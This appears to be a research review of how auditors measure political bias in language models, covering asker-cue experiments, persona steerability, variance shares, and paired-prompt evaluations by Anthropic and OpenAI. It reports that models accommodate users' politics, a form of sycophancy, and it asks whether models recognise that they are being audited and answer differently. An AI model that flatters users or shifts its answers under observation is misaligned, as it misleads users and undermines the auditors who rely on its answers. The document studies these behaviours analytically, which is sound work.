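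Politics differs from personality in that people don't agree on which answers are flattering. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, telling the models outright that they were being audited barely changed their answers. Either the models had already identified the questions as an audit, so the announcement added no information, or identifying an audit doesn't affect their political answers. An auditor could test this by embedding the questions in something that doesn't look like a test, but that would change the format as well as the models' ability to detect an audit.

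### A cue or an instruction

The sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" describes the asker, but a model could take it as a request for a conservative Republican's view, much as "explain this as a physicist" asks for a physicist's explanation. A conservative user may get a conservative answer either way, though the difference matters for static audits. If the model treats the sentence as an instruction, the experiment measures steerability and provides little evidence about how the model answers without one.

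Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models expected a Democratic answer even with no introduction, when there was nothing to obey. They add that if models were only following instructions, those with stronger views should comply less, which is the opposite of the correlation they found. The second argument fails because if every model obeyed perfectly and ended up at the same conservative position, those that started further left would shift more, and the correlation between baseline and shift would be exactly 1. The first argument is better, but it concerns the baseline and doesn't explain how an introduction changes the answers. Törnberg and Schimmel concede that some instruction-following almost certainly contributes.

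The think-tank conditions are probably better evidence. The statement "I'm a researcher at the Heritage Foundation studying policy attitudes" moved answers to the right, even though it is hard to read as a request for conservative opinions.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024) compared cues and instructions directly in *GermanPartiesQA*. They gave models 418 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat and introduced leading German politicians either as the asker ("I am Friedrich Merz") or as a role for the model ("You are Friedrich Merz"). They expected the role to have a much stronger effect. The table shows by how many percentage points each version raised ChatGPT-3.5's agreement with the politician's own party.

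| Politician's party | "I am" | "You are" |
|---|---|---|
| Left | +10.3 | +6.6 |
| Greens | +9.5 | +6.5 |
| SPD (centre-left) | +4.7 | +5.1 |
| FDP (liberal) | +8.7 | +7.7 |
| CDU-CSU (centre-right) | +8.7 | +13.1 |
| AfD (far right) | +11.3 | +12.7 |

The average shifts are 8.9 and 8.6 points, so the model moved about as much when the user claimed to be a politician as when it was told to play one. In the published version, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) attribute the shifts to steerability and reject the label of sycophancy. The result supports the instruction reading, at least for an old model and for named politicians whose positions are public knowledge. Newer models may well respond differently to the two prompts.

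A sycophantic model should respond more to an opinion the user has just expressed than to a group label. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested this on 13 models in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They wrote 450 short news items with evidence for both a left-wing and a right-wing position, and asked the models for an opinion on each. Some prompts described the user's political type, taken from Pew's typology. Others included a first-person argument for one side, with no clue to the user's identity, and some combined the description and the argument. A panel of three LLM judges scored the answers from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

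The description alone moved all 13 models in the expected direction, but models that were more sensitive to descriptions tended to be less sensitive to arguments (a rank correlation of −0.76). The gap between answers to users described as right-wing and left-wing types was 15.8 points for Kimi K2.5 and 4.6 for Llama 3.3. When the user argued for a side instead, Llama's gap was 10.3 points, and Kimi moved 5.2 points away from the user's opinion. When a user described as a "Committed Conservative" argued for the left-wing position, Kimi's answer still moved 6.9 points to the right.

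Kimi seems to supply the analysis it associates with the group even when the individual has just disagreed with the group, which is hard to call flattery. The prompt may encourage this by stating that the analysis is for a user with the given background. The judges agreed with each other less when a prompt contained both signals, so the exact effect sizes in those cases are uncertain. Fu and colleagues moved the description and the argument to different parts of the prompt for two models, and both effects remained.

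Slant was also harder to recognize in answers to prompts that only described the user than in answers to users who argued for a side. The judges said that an answer treated one side as the only defensible one in 18 percent of cases when the prompt had no political signal, 30 percent when it described the user, and 38 percent when the user argued for a side.

Another way to avoid the instruction problem is to have simulated users reveal their views in natural conversation. Timoneda's scripted users never name a party, but they mention their views on abortion over several turns before asking whether it should be legal. On a scale from 0 (always illegal) to 10 (always legal), GPT-5.5 averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users, 4.8 for strongly conservative ones and 6.8 for users who had revealed nothing. The other five systems refused at least three-quarters of the time, so the estimates for them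 rest on few answers, or none for Gemma. In *AI Pandering* (2026), programs posing as users also left their ideology unstated, and ChatGPT and Grok still adapted to them. The users in these experiments never told a system to answer as a conservative, so such an instruction cannot explain the results.

### Sycophancy and its suspected causes

Auditors can observe accommodation, and sycophancy is one possible explanation for it. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes sycophancy from "perspective mimesis", in which a model describes an event from the user's viewpoint without agreeing with the user. A forced-choice questionnaire cannot distinguish the two, because the model could answer "agree" in either case.

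Preference training is the usual suspected cause, because the reward model learns human raters' preference for agreeable answers and passes it on to the language model. Timoneda connects this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Past some point, training a model to satisfy the raters makes its answers worse by the standard their judgments were supposed to capture.

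Macmillan-Scott and colleagues summarize the evidence that models adjust their answers to match the user's views. Perez and colleagues (2023) found that models often repeat a user's preferred answer and that reinforcement learning from human feedback can make this worse. Wei and colleagues found that larger models and instruction-tuned ones were more sycophantic on subjective questions, including political ones where the prompt described the user as liberal or conservative. This suggests that instruction tuning and scale contribute to sycophancy, along with the raters who provide the human feedback.

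Some accommodation may come from pre-training. The text a model learns to continue includes many passages that begin with a conservative introducing himself, and most of them presumably go on to express conservative opinions. Radford Neal made a similar objection in a comment on the LessWrong post *evaluating llama 3 for political sycophancy*, describing such behaviour as a natural tendency of language models that later training might or might not remove. If he is right, the main problem with preference training is that it leaves the tendency in place. The asker-cue experiments described here cannot settle this, because they test finished models and do not compare the same model before and after each stage of training.

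Developers can evidently suppress accommodation on some subjects. On Timoneda's control topic, whether pineapple belongs on pizza, all six systems adapted to the user's taste, but Gemma refused to take a side on abortion in all 900 of its answers. The suppression was incomplete, since Gemma's replies leaned toward strongly liberal users while they were still explaining their views, reaching 7.0 on the ten-point scale before returning to the midpoint.

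### Beyond American politics

The largest replication outside the United States is a Brazilian study, *LLMs are ideological chameleons* (Soares, Almeida and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 56 pairs of opposing statements on Brazilian politics and had 21 models rate each statement in Portuguese, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). A model's position is its agreement with the right-wing statements minus its agreement with the left-wing ones, averaged over the pairs, so the scale runs from −4 to +4. The system prompt was either empty or told the model that its user identified with the left or with the right. This wording is harder to read as an instruction to answer from a political viewpoint than "As a conservative Republican", because it only describes the user.

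All 21 models shifted towards the user's politics, whether the user was left-wing or right-wing, often by more than the models differed from one another at baseline. Most moved from left of centre to right of centre when the user was right-wing. The shifts were largest on the economy and security and smallest on democratic institutions and corruption. Model size made no significant difference. This appears to conflict with Wei and colleagues' finding on scale, but Soares and colleagues compared models from different developers, which also differ in many aspects of their training.

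A small shift in this study doesn't necessarily mean that a model held a stable position. Llama 3.1 8B was among the models that shifted least, but it also agreed with more than 90 percent of the statements regardless of who was asking. Agreeing with both statements in a pair gives a score of zero, so a model that agrees with everything shows no shift.

Most models moved further for right-wing users than for left-wing ones, as in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment. Soares and colleagues caution that the statements, which were written by language models, could explain this difference. If the right-wing statements happened to be more strongly worded, models would endorse them less at baseline and have more room to move. Grok 4.1 Fast, the only model to start right of centre, moved further for left-wing users, which suggests that the starting point matters. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash also moved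 further for left-wing users, even though it started on the left.

Other studies differ on which side models accommodate more. *German Voter Personas Can Radicalize LLM Chatbots via the Echo Chamber Effect* (Bleick, Feldhus and colleagues) found that personas of some parties, such as the AfD, influenced models more than others. In POLI-SHIFT, most models moved further for liberals. GPT-5.5's answers on abortion moved by roughly similar amounts, about 1.6 points for strong liberals and 2.0 for strong conservatives. The direction of the asymmetry seems to depend on the models, the questions and the scale, including how much room the scale leaves on each side of the baseline. Törnberg and Schimmel's ratio of eight to one should therefore not serve as a general estimate.

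These experiments may also understate accommodation, because the asker makes only one statement. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), whose topics include the Brazilian presidents Lula and Bolsonaro, compared direct questions with debates in which the user argued for a position. Llama 4 Maverick was sycophantic on 34 percent of the 38 topics in response to direct questions and on 95 percent in debate.

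## Experiments that tell the model which views to hold

An auditor can also tell the model directly what to believe. A persona instruction, such as "You are a committed socialist", usually goes in the system prompt, so it applies to every answer in the conversation. Unlike the asker cues of Törnberg and Schimmel, it makes clear that the model should adapt.

If a model gives conservative answers after such an instruction, the answers are evidence of its reachable range, meaning the political positions that instructions can get it to express. They don't show what the model would have said otherwise. This range matters in practice because companies and users often give models personas. In April 2025, Batzner and colleagues counted 22 chatbots on the role-play platform Character.ai that imitated Alice Weidel, co-leader of the German far-right party AfD. Together, these chatbots had taken part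 in 341,486 chats.

### Twelve personas and seven models

Over two days in May 2026, Bućan and colleagues gave seven commercial models 70 items from the 8Values quiz: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek v3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview. Each model took the quiz ten times under each of 12 personas and ten times with no persona, for a total of 63,700 responses. For every item, the model had to pick one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

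The personas cover four political directions (economic left, economic right, libertarian and authoritarian), each in a moderate, a strong and an extreme version. They are 70 to 250 words long and address the model directly, with phrases such as "You believe". The extreme left-wing persona describes all wealth as structural theft. The quiz produces four scores from 0 to 100. The main analysis uses the economic score, where 100 is fully left-wing, and the society score, which runs from traditional (0) to progressive (100).

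To test whether the length of an instruction alone shifts the answers, Bućan and colleagues gave DeepSeek a 228-word persona with no political content. It moved the model by 3.9 points, compared with an average of 37.8 for the four extreme personas. They ran this check only on DeepSeek, but the gap is so wide that length is unlikely to matter much for the other models.

### How far a model travels and where it arrives

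Write *μ* for a model's average position, a point with an economic and a society coordinate. The displacement of model *m* under persona *c* is the straight-line distance from its position with no persona ("ref"). Its dispersion *D* is the average displacement over the 12 personas:

$$d_{m,c} = \lVert \mu_{m,c} - \mu_{m,\text{ref}} \rVert, \qquad D_m = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{c=1}^{12} d_{m,c}$$

Proximity is the distance between the model's coordinate *x* on the axis that the persona targets and the relevant end of that axis, *t*, which is 0 or 100:

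$$p_{m,c} = \lvert x_{m,c} - t_c \rvert$$

Despite the name, a lower value means that the model came closer.

The two measures can easily give different results. Suppose a model starts at 65 on the economic axis, somewhat left of centre. An extreme left-wing persona moves it to 92, and an extreme right-wing one moves it to 11. It shifts 27 points to the left and 54 to the right, so by displacement it appears to respond twice as strongly to the right-wing persona. But it had further to move in that direction, and it stopped 11 points short of the right end compared with 8 points short of the left end, so it matched the left-wing persona slightly more closely.

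The real averages for the extreme personas look much the same on economics:

| Persona | Displacement | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.8 | 7.9 |
| Economic right | 52.0 | 11.5 |
| Libertarian | 25.5 | 27.3 |
| Authoritarian | 49.3 | 17.1 |

With no persona, six of the seven models were left of centre on economics and all seven were on the progressive side of the society axis. Bućan and colleagues therefore suggest that when studies find models easier to push to the right, the finding may only reflect where the models start.

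The models' starting point explains the asymmetry on economics but only part of it on authority, where the authoritarian persona moved the models further and also brought them closer to its target. The society axis is an awkward measure here, since a libertarian need not be a progressive, but the quiz also has a government axis that runs from authority (0) to liberty (100). The models started at about 56 on that axis, on average. The authoritarian persona moved them 49.9 of the 56 points available in its direction (89 percent), and the libertarian persona moved them 29.3 of 44 (67 percent). The rest of the asymmetry could come from the models or from the personas, because nobody has shown that the two persona texts are equally extreme.

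Averaging over opposed personas removes most of the problem. In the invented example, the two displacements add up to 81 points, the distance between the two end positions, and would do so from any starting point in between. Movement on the second axis complicates this a little, but dispersion is still a fairer way to compare models than displacement in a single direction.

### Which models move most

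The table shows each model's dispersion next to the results of two smaller follow-up experiments, for which Bućan and colleagues wrote personas that combine two political views, such as left-wing and authoritarian. For each model, they joined the four resulting positions on the square chart into a quadrilateral and calculated how much of the chart it covers.

| Model | Dispersion | Coverage, economy and government | Coverage, economy and society |
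|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 33.3 | 30.9% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 33.3 | 38.7% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 31.4 | 33.6% | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.2 | 15.3% | 11.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 28.8 | 33.9% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 26.5 | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 24.0 | 14.5% | 10.6% |

The dispersion ranking is uncertain because the confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlap heavily. Bućan and colleagues sort the models into a top three and a bottom four and report *p* = .029 for the difference, but they note that they chose the split after seeing the results. This makes the test uninformative, because there are 35 ways to pick three models out of seven, and picking the three highest gives *p* = 1/35 = .029 whatever the scores are.

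The models differ more clearly in coverage than in dispersion. Claude and Grok have almost the same dispersion, but Grok covers two to three times as much of the chart. A model can therefore respond well to a persona with one political theme but poorly to one that combines two.

Some combinations of views are harder for models to reach than others. All seven models came closer to the progressive left and the traditional right than to the traditional left or the progressive right. Debevc and colleagues found something similar in eight open models, most of which failed to become more authoritarian when told to be left-wing and authoritarian. Models may have learned that certain views go together. But many quiz items also count towards several axes, which makes some positions hard for anyone to reach, and the follow-ups cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

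Personas also shifted the models' views on topics the personas didn't mention. The authoritarian-right persona covered only economics and government, yet it moved every model to the traditional side of the society axis. A company that asked for a pro-market, law-and-order assistant would probably get traditional social views as well.

### Stronger wording and refusals

Stronger personas did not always produce more movement. On the economic axis, five of the seven models scored less left-wing under the extreme left-wing persona than under the strong one. Across both axes combined, only Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok moved less under the extreme persona, because Kimi and Qwen kept moving on the society axis. Bućan and colleagues call this saturation. Neutral answers do not explain the reversal, since the models chose them 1.9 percent of the time under the extreme left-wing persona, compared with 37.9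 percent with no persona.

Bućan and colleagues see saturation as evidence against pure sycophancy, reasoning that the answers of a model that simply mirrored its instructions would keep shifting. They mention safety training as a possible cause, but the quiz could produce the same pattern even if the model followed its instructions fully. For example, a social democrat would agree that governments should regulate markets to protect consumers, but a revolutionary who wants to abolish markets might not, and a model that played the revolutionary faithfully would then lose left-wing points. Bućan and colleagues leave this possibility open and treat the counts as descriptive.

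Extreme personas also made the models more alike. For each persona, the team calculated how much each model's answer to each item had shifted, then correlated these shifts between models. The average correlation was 0.34 to 0.46 for the moderate personas and 0.66 to 0.81 for the extreme ones. An extreme text settles the answer to most items, so any models that follow it competently will agree, whether or not the seven companies have trained the same politics into them.

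The models hardly ever refused to answer. Bućan and colleagues quote a refusal rate of 1.19 percent, but this comes from a small test of DeepSeek alone, in which the prompt offered refusal as an option and the model refused 5 of 420 questions, so it is weak evidence about the other six models. In the main experiment, the prompt required an answer, and after one retry only six of the 63,700 responses were refusals. In the two follow-ups, the only refusals came from Claude without a persona, when it sometimes declined to give its own opinion.

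### Over 90 percent or under 3 percent

Bućan and colleagues also split the variance of the scores by source. The persona accounted for 88.2 percent on the economic axis and 93.1 percent on the society axis, while the choice of model accounted for 2.5 and 0.7 percent. They conclude that a model's static position captures very little of what matters once people give it instructions.

Sakhawat and colleagues had found almost exactly the opposite. They also tested seven models and also used 8Values, among other quizzes, so the economic results are easy to compare:

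| | Sakhawat and colleagues | Bućan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varied in the prompt | Ten neutral openings | Twelve political personas and a reference prompt |
| Variance share of the model | 98.1% | 2.5% |
| Variance share of the prompt | 0.4% | 88.2% |

Both results can be correct, because a variance share is a fraction of a total, and the auditor's choice of prompts largely determines the total:

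$$\text{model share} = \frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + V_{\text{prompt}} + V_{\text{interaction}} + V_{\text{residual}}}$$

The interaction term is the variance that arises when models respond differently to the same prompt.

If two models average −1.0 and −0.6 on a scale from −5 (left) to +5 (right), each is 0.2 from their midpoint, so the variance between models is 0.2² = 0.04. Suppose both models are then given two prompts, one that shifts every answer left and one that shifts every answer right by the same amount, and there is no random noise.

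| Shift caused by the prompts | Variance from models | Variance from prompts | Model share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 (a neutral rewording) | 0.04 | 0.01 | 80% |
| ±0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 50% |
| ±1.5 (opposed personas) | 0.04 | 2.25 | 1.7% |

The models and the gap between them are the same in every row. An auditor can get almost any model share by choosing milder or stronger prompts. The choice of models also matters, since including one very unusual model would raise the model share.

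Bućan and colleagues accept that the high share for personas is partly built into their design, but they argue that the low share for models is a real finding, because a model that didn't shift with the persona would have raised it. In the example, such a model would have raised it only slightly. Suppose the first model still shifts by ±1.5 and the second does not shift at all. The prompt and interaction variances are then 0.5625 each, and the model share is 0.04/1.165, or 3.4 percent. The difference in how the two models respond to personas appears in the interaction term, whose share rises from zero to 48 percent.

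The actual interaction shares were 8.4 percent on the economic axis and 5.1 percent on the society axis. Shares this small are good evidence that none of the seven models ignored its personas, but the models may still have responded by different amounts. If the second model in the example shifts by ±0.9, 60 percent as far as the first, the prompt accounts for 92 percent of the variance, the model for 2.5 percent and the interaction for 6 percent, which is close to the published results. A large practical difference between two models can therefore look negligible as a share of variance. Measuring how many points each model moves avoids this problem, and the results are comparable across audits that use the same prompts and scale.

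### Playing a German politician

A persona at the far end of a scale has no real counterpart, so nobody can check whether the model played it accurately. Batzner and colleagues avoided this problem by using real politicians as personas and comparing the answers with their parties' official positions on voting-advice statements. The 2025 version of their study found large differences between models. Assigning the persona of the conservative leader Friedrich Merz raised agreement with his party, the CDU-CSU, by more than 24 percent for GPT-4o, more than 12 percent for Command R+ and about 2 percent for Claude 3 Sonnet.

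Claude's small shift comes at least as much from avoiding positions as from holding firm ones. The scoring gives half a point when either the model or the party is neutral and the other is not. When Batzner and colleagues counted only exact matches, Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement with the Greens without a persona fell from 63.4 to 27.0 percent, because so many of its answers were neutral.

ChatGPT-3.5 imitated the AfD poorly when told that it was the party's Alice Weidel. Batzner and colleagues reported in 2024 that its answers scored 56 percent agreement with the AfD, but 64 percent with both the CDU-CSU and the liberal FDP. Answering "neutral" to every statement would score at least 50 percent with any party. The most popular Weidel chatbot on Character.ai did little better than ChatGPT-3.5, with 58 percent agreement with the AfD.

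This may reflect poor knowledge of the parties' positions rather than resistance to far-right views. When Batzner and colleagues asked the models directly how each party had responded to each statement, the answers were often wrong, especially for the two big centre parties. A steerability test based on party positions therefore measures a model's knowledge of those positions as well as its readiness to adopt them. The more abstract personas of Bućan and colleagues avoid this confound because they specify the views to adopt.

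### Two hundred thousand biographies

Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had four small open models take the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 people described in short invented biographies. They then added "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every biography. The right-authoritarian label moved all four models clearly towards the authoritarian right. Llama moved the most, by 2.2 points on the economic axis and 3.2 on the social axis. The left-libertarian label generally had less effect, and they suggest this may be because the models already leaned that way.

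*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, a larger study by the same team, repeated this with seven models. In the three with at least 70 billion parameters, the right-authoritarian label moved the economic score by 4.7 to 5.6 points and the social score by 6.9 to 7.2. The left-libertarian label moved the economic score by 0.9 to 1.8 points and the social score by 1.9 to 2.4. These models started in the left-libertarian quadrant, so the smaller shifts are again weak evidence that they complied less with that label.

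Three of the four small models, however, moved to the right on economics when told to be left-libertarian, and their starting positions can't explain movement in the wrong direction. The models might have associated "libertarian" with free markets, as Americans often do, but the two studies tested the same four small models and their results for this label disagree completely. The table shows the economic shift in points, where positive means to the right.

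| Model | 2024 study | Larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −2.18 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.16 | −0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.15 | +2.83 |
| Zephyr 7B | −1.99 | +1.12 |

All four signs are reversed. The larger study cleaned up the biographies first, but that seems unlikely to turn a clear shift to the left into one to the right. Each average is taken over 200,000 personas, so sampling error is not the cause either. Something about the procedure affected the results more than the political label did, so the direction in which small models move on economics is probably not worth interpreting.

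The biographies also affected answers without any added label. Models gave more left-wing answers when playing people connected with history and more right-wing answers when playing people connected with business. Some biographies mention politics, so occupation alone does not explain these differences. Across all the biographies, the larger models' positions covered 37 to 49 percent of the compass, compared with 14 to 35 percent for the small models.

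### When the instruction fails

In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) found that system prompts had little effect on most models' answers, which seems to contradict the 88 to 93 percent reported by Bućan and colleagues. Their test has 200 yes-or-no questions, half on economic freedom and half on personal freedom. The first system prompts told the model to act as a political consultant, or in a similar role, with a left or right position. Most models, including GPT-4.1, changed few answers, but the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the two small versions of GPT-5 were exceptions. Adding positions on nine specific topics to the system prompt made little difference.

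Examples worked better. Bianchi and colleagues included four political questions in the user's message, already answered from the left or from the right, and then asked a new one. Newer and larger models now shifted substantially, especially on economic freedom.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Telling a model to answer as a consultant with a left-wing position is a much weaker instruction than giving it a page of beliefs written in the second person. Many of the models that Bianchi and colleagues tested were small and ran at reduced numerical precision. The user's message in the system-prompt experiments also contained four non-political questions with randomly chosen answers, which may have weakened the persona's effect. And "left" and "right" do not correspond neatly to positions on personal freedom, so even a model that followed the instruction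 fully might show a small difference there.

The answer format also affected the results. When the team reversed the questions so that "yes" became the less liberal answer, most models shifted in unexpected directions, which suggests that part of the original shift had little to do with politics. A final experiment combined both versions in six languages, and the newest models adapted in the expected direction. The high steerability that Bućan and colleagues report is therefore plausible for recent commercial models with detailed personas, but it does not hold for language models or system prompts in general.

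That result also comes from questionnaires. When Debevc and colleagues had models with political personas detect hate speech instead, the persona mattered less than the model's size or the group under attack.

### Whether movement is good

If one model moves 33 points on average and another moves 24, whether the first is better depends on what an assistant is for. Sorensen and colleagues (2024) describe an ideal called steerable pluralism, in which a model can faithfully represent many value systems. On this view, moving further is better, because a socialist and a conservative can each get a good speech from the same assistant, and the company that built it does not impose its own politics on either. The opposing view is that a model moves easily because training has rewarded it for agreeing, so the 33 points measure sycophancy.

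Little movement is just as ambiguous, since it could reflect consistent principles or a rigid model that avoids political subjects. DeepSeek moved least, and Bućan and colleagues suggest that content filtering may be another reason. Other researchers have documented such filtering in Chinese models on the question of Taiwan, but Bućan and colleagues have no direct evidence that it affected this quiz.

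Batzner and colleagues object to calling such shifts sycophancy because a benchmark cannot detect flattery. Their term, "persona-based steerability", describes what they measured more accurately, but it sounds more reassuring than their finding that "I am" and "You are" have nearly the same effect. A user who writes "You are Friedrich Merz" has asked for Merz's opinions, but one who writes "I am Friedrich Merz" has not. If a model treats the two alike, it gives people their own party's positions whether or not they wanted them, and the argument from respect for users covers only those who asked.

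How far a model's answers move cannot settle the dispute, since a model that argues an assigned view well and one that flatters the user might move equally far. It would help to know whether the model's factual claims stay the same under every persona, and whether its conservative answers resemble those of actual conservatives. Closeness to the conservative end of a scale is a poor measure of that resemblance, because it gives the highest score to the most extreme answer, and few voters hold such extreme views.

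Bućan and colleagues argue that limits on a model's range are a more serious problem than a biased starting point. Anyone who controls the system prompt can move the starting point, but only retraining or some other change to the model can open up positions it cannot reach. This is a fair point about companies that build products on top of a model, but it is less convincing for the many people who use a chatbot without a persona, because what they get is close to the starting point. Some limits may also be desirable, though somebody has to decide where to set them. Few schools, for example, would want a tutor that can become a hardline authoritarian on request.

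The disagreement is then as much about who has the authority to set the model's politics as about distance. For a school tutor, Bućan and colleagues list parents, schools, companies and regulators as candidates to set the default. A person who writes a persona can answer for it. But software can now infer a profile from a user's past conversations and refine it automatically, so that nobody has chosen the resulting politics and the user may be unable to see them.

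## Matched writing tasks and ratings of free text

People rarely ask a chatbot to complete a questionnaire or tell them how to vote. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75 percent of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01 percent. Some auditors therefore ask models for essays, arguments or advice, and have people or an LLM judge score the text. These audits usually use a fixed set of prompts, as static audits do, but many also include opposed versions of each request, so comparing the two answers works like an experiment.

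### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) covers 150 topics from US politics, each with two opposing positions. It uses nine types of task for each topic, which gives 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair makes the same request for both sides, such as a persuasive essay, a funny story that argues for the position, or the research that supports it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge, compares the two answers and chooses between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful". It judges arguments on evidence and persuasiveness, stories on originality and execution, and analysis on accuracy and clarity. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a pair passes if the judge gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5. The even-handedness score is the percentage of pairs that pass, so it doesn't show which side got the worse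 answers in the pairs that fail.

Two further scores rate each answer separately, one for how much it acknowledges opposing perspectives and the other for whether the model refused. The refusal score is necessary because two refusals are equally unhelpful, so a model that refused everything could get a perfect score for even-handedness.

In November 2025, the scores for even-handedness were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 percent for Grok 4, 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 percent for GPT-5 and 66 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic treats the first four as roughly equal. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46 percent of its answers. Refusals ranged from almost none for Grok to 9 percent for Llama.

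The models ran under unequal conditions. The Claude models had the Claude.ai system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed. Grok and Llama had their own, and GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic found that system prompts can change the score appreciably, so GPT-5's score of 89 percent may not apply to ChatGPT.

Claude's scores have since risen. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6. In October 2026 Anthropic announced 99 percent for its three Claude 5.5 models. A machine-run news site could not find the number of pairs, the judge or the margin of error behind that figure, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). If the test still has 1,350 pairs, going from 95 to 99 percent means about 14 pairs fail instead of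 68. Either better answers or a more lenient judge could explain the change.

### OpenAI's five levels of slant

OpenAI wrote roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic: strongly liberal, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative and strongly conservative. The neutral question about the Mexican border asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The strongly conservative one says the US is "being invaded" and asks why the military isn't making the border safer.

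OpenAI's standard is that a model's objectivity should not vary with the slant of the prompt. The model may mirror the user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts should stay neutral. GPT-5 judges each answer on the five axes described earlier and gives an overall score from 0 (no bias) to 1. Write *S*(*c*) for this score under slant *c*. The standard then requires

$$E[S(c)] - E[S(\text{neutral})] = 0 \quad \text{for every slant } c$$

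The models came close to meeting the standard for mildly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias for strongly slanted ones, and the strongly liberal prompts had the larger effect. Among the older models, o3 and GPT-4o had the highest overall bias scores, at 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. These scores are hard to interpret because even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero.

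The overall score also doesn't show which way a response leans. A strongly liberal prompt could raise it because the model joined in or because it scolded the user. The separate axes help distinguish these cases. Models often stated political opinions as their own, covered one side more fully or amplified the user's language, but they rarely dismissed the user's viewpoint, so they seem to have accommodated users more than resisted them.

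As with the loaded premises in POLI-SHIFT, the versions are effectively different questions. For one cultural topic, the neutral prompt is "Are young moms happy?", while the strongly conservative one is about why so many young women are "brainwashed" into seeing children as a curse. The answers should differ in content, so the judge has to decide how much of the difference is bias.

OpenAI also applied its method to real traffic and estimated that under 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If politics made up the same share of ChatGPT's traffic as it does of Claude's US traffic, the upper limit would be about 0.17 percent of political responses showing signs of bias, which is still low but 17 times the published figure.

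### What outsiders found

Both companies wrote their own test, chose their own model as the judge and reported on their own products. Anthropic published all its prompts and grading instructions, so others can repeat the test. OpenAI's announcement has ten sample prompts and a simplified version of the instructions, which is not enough to repeat its test. Anthropic says three outside organisations, including the Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, are working with it on a broader review.

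In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), an outside team used Anthropic's 1,350 pairs to test models that the team had trained itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, and a related Claude model had produced the training examples. The team warns that the judge may favour the style of a related model, a concern that also applies to Anthropic's own scores.

Amayuelas and colleagues came closer to an independent check by applying Anthropic's grading instructions to their own multilingual collection of passages, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 was even-handed in 81 percent of pairs, GPT-5.4 mini in 84 percent and Mistral Large in 99 percent. The Claude and GPT scores are lower than those of the larger models in Anthropic's test, but the prompts and languages also differed, so the lower scores don't refute Anthropic's results. The results do show that a model's even-handedness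 can change from one set of prompts to another.

The Stochastic Parrot ran 36 pairs of its own on two of the Claude 5.5 models, with a judge from another company, and 34 to 36 pairs passed. Even if all 36 pairs pass, the true pass rate could be about 90 percent, so the test is too small to confirm the 99 percent.

A Washington Post test, described in Schaul (2026), *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, gave much less favorable results. The newspaper asked models more than two dozen policy questions and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter recorded whether each answer had a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, while Gemini presented both sides in over 90 percent. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43 percent of its answers.

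This can be consistent with a high score on paired prompts. Anthropic's test mostly consists of requests to argue one side, then the other, while the Post asked what should happen and let the model choose. The Post's 30-word limit is a serious weakness because it leaves little room for a second argument. Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect ordinary use, and OpenAI said it could not reproduce the results.

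### Two and a half million writing requests

The companies wrote their own prompts, but Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built those in *IssueBench* from messages people had sent to chatbots. They started with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of conversations and used a classifier to find the political ones. From these they extracted 212 issues and 3,916 templates, such as "write me a poeem about" (original spelling). Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version ("capitalism", "capitalism being good", "capitalism being bad"), which makes 212 × 3 × 3,916 = 2,490,576 prompts. The experiments used 1,000 of the templates and eight models from 2024.

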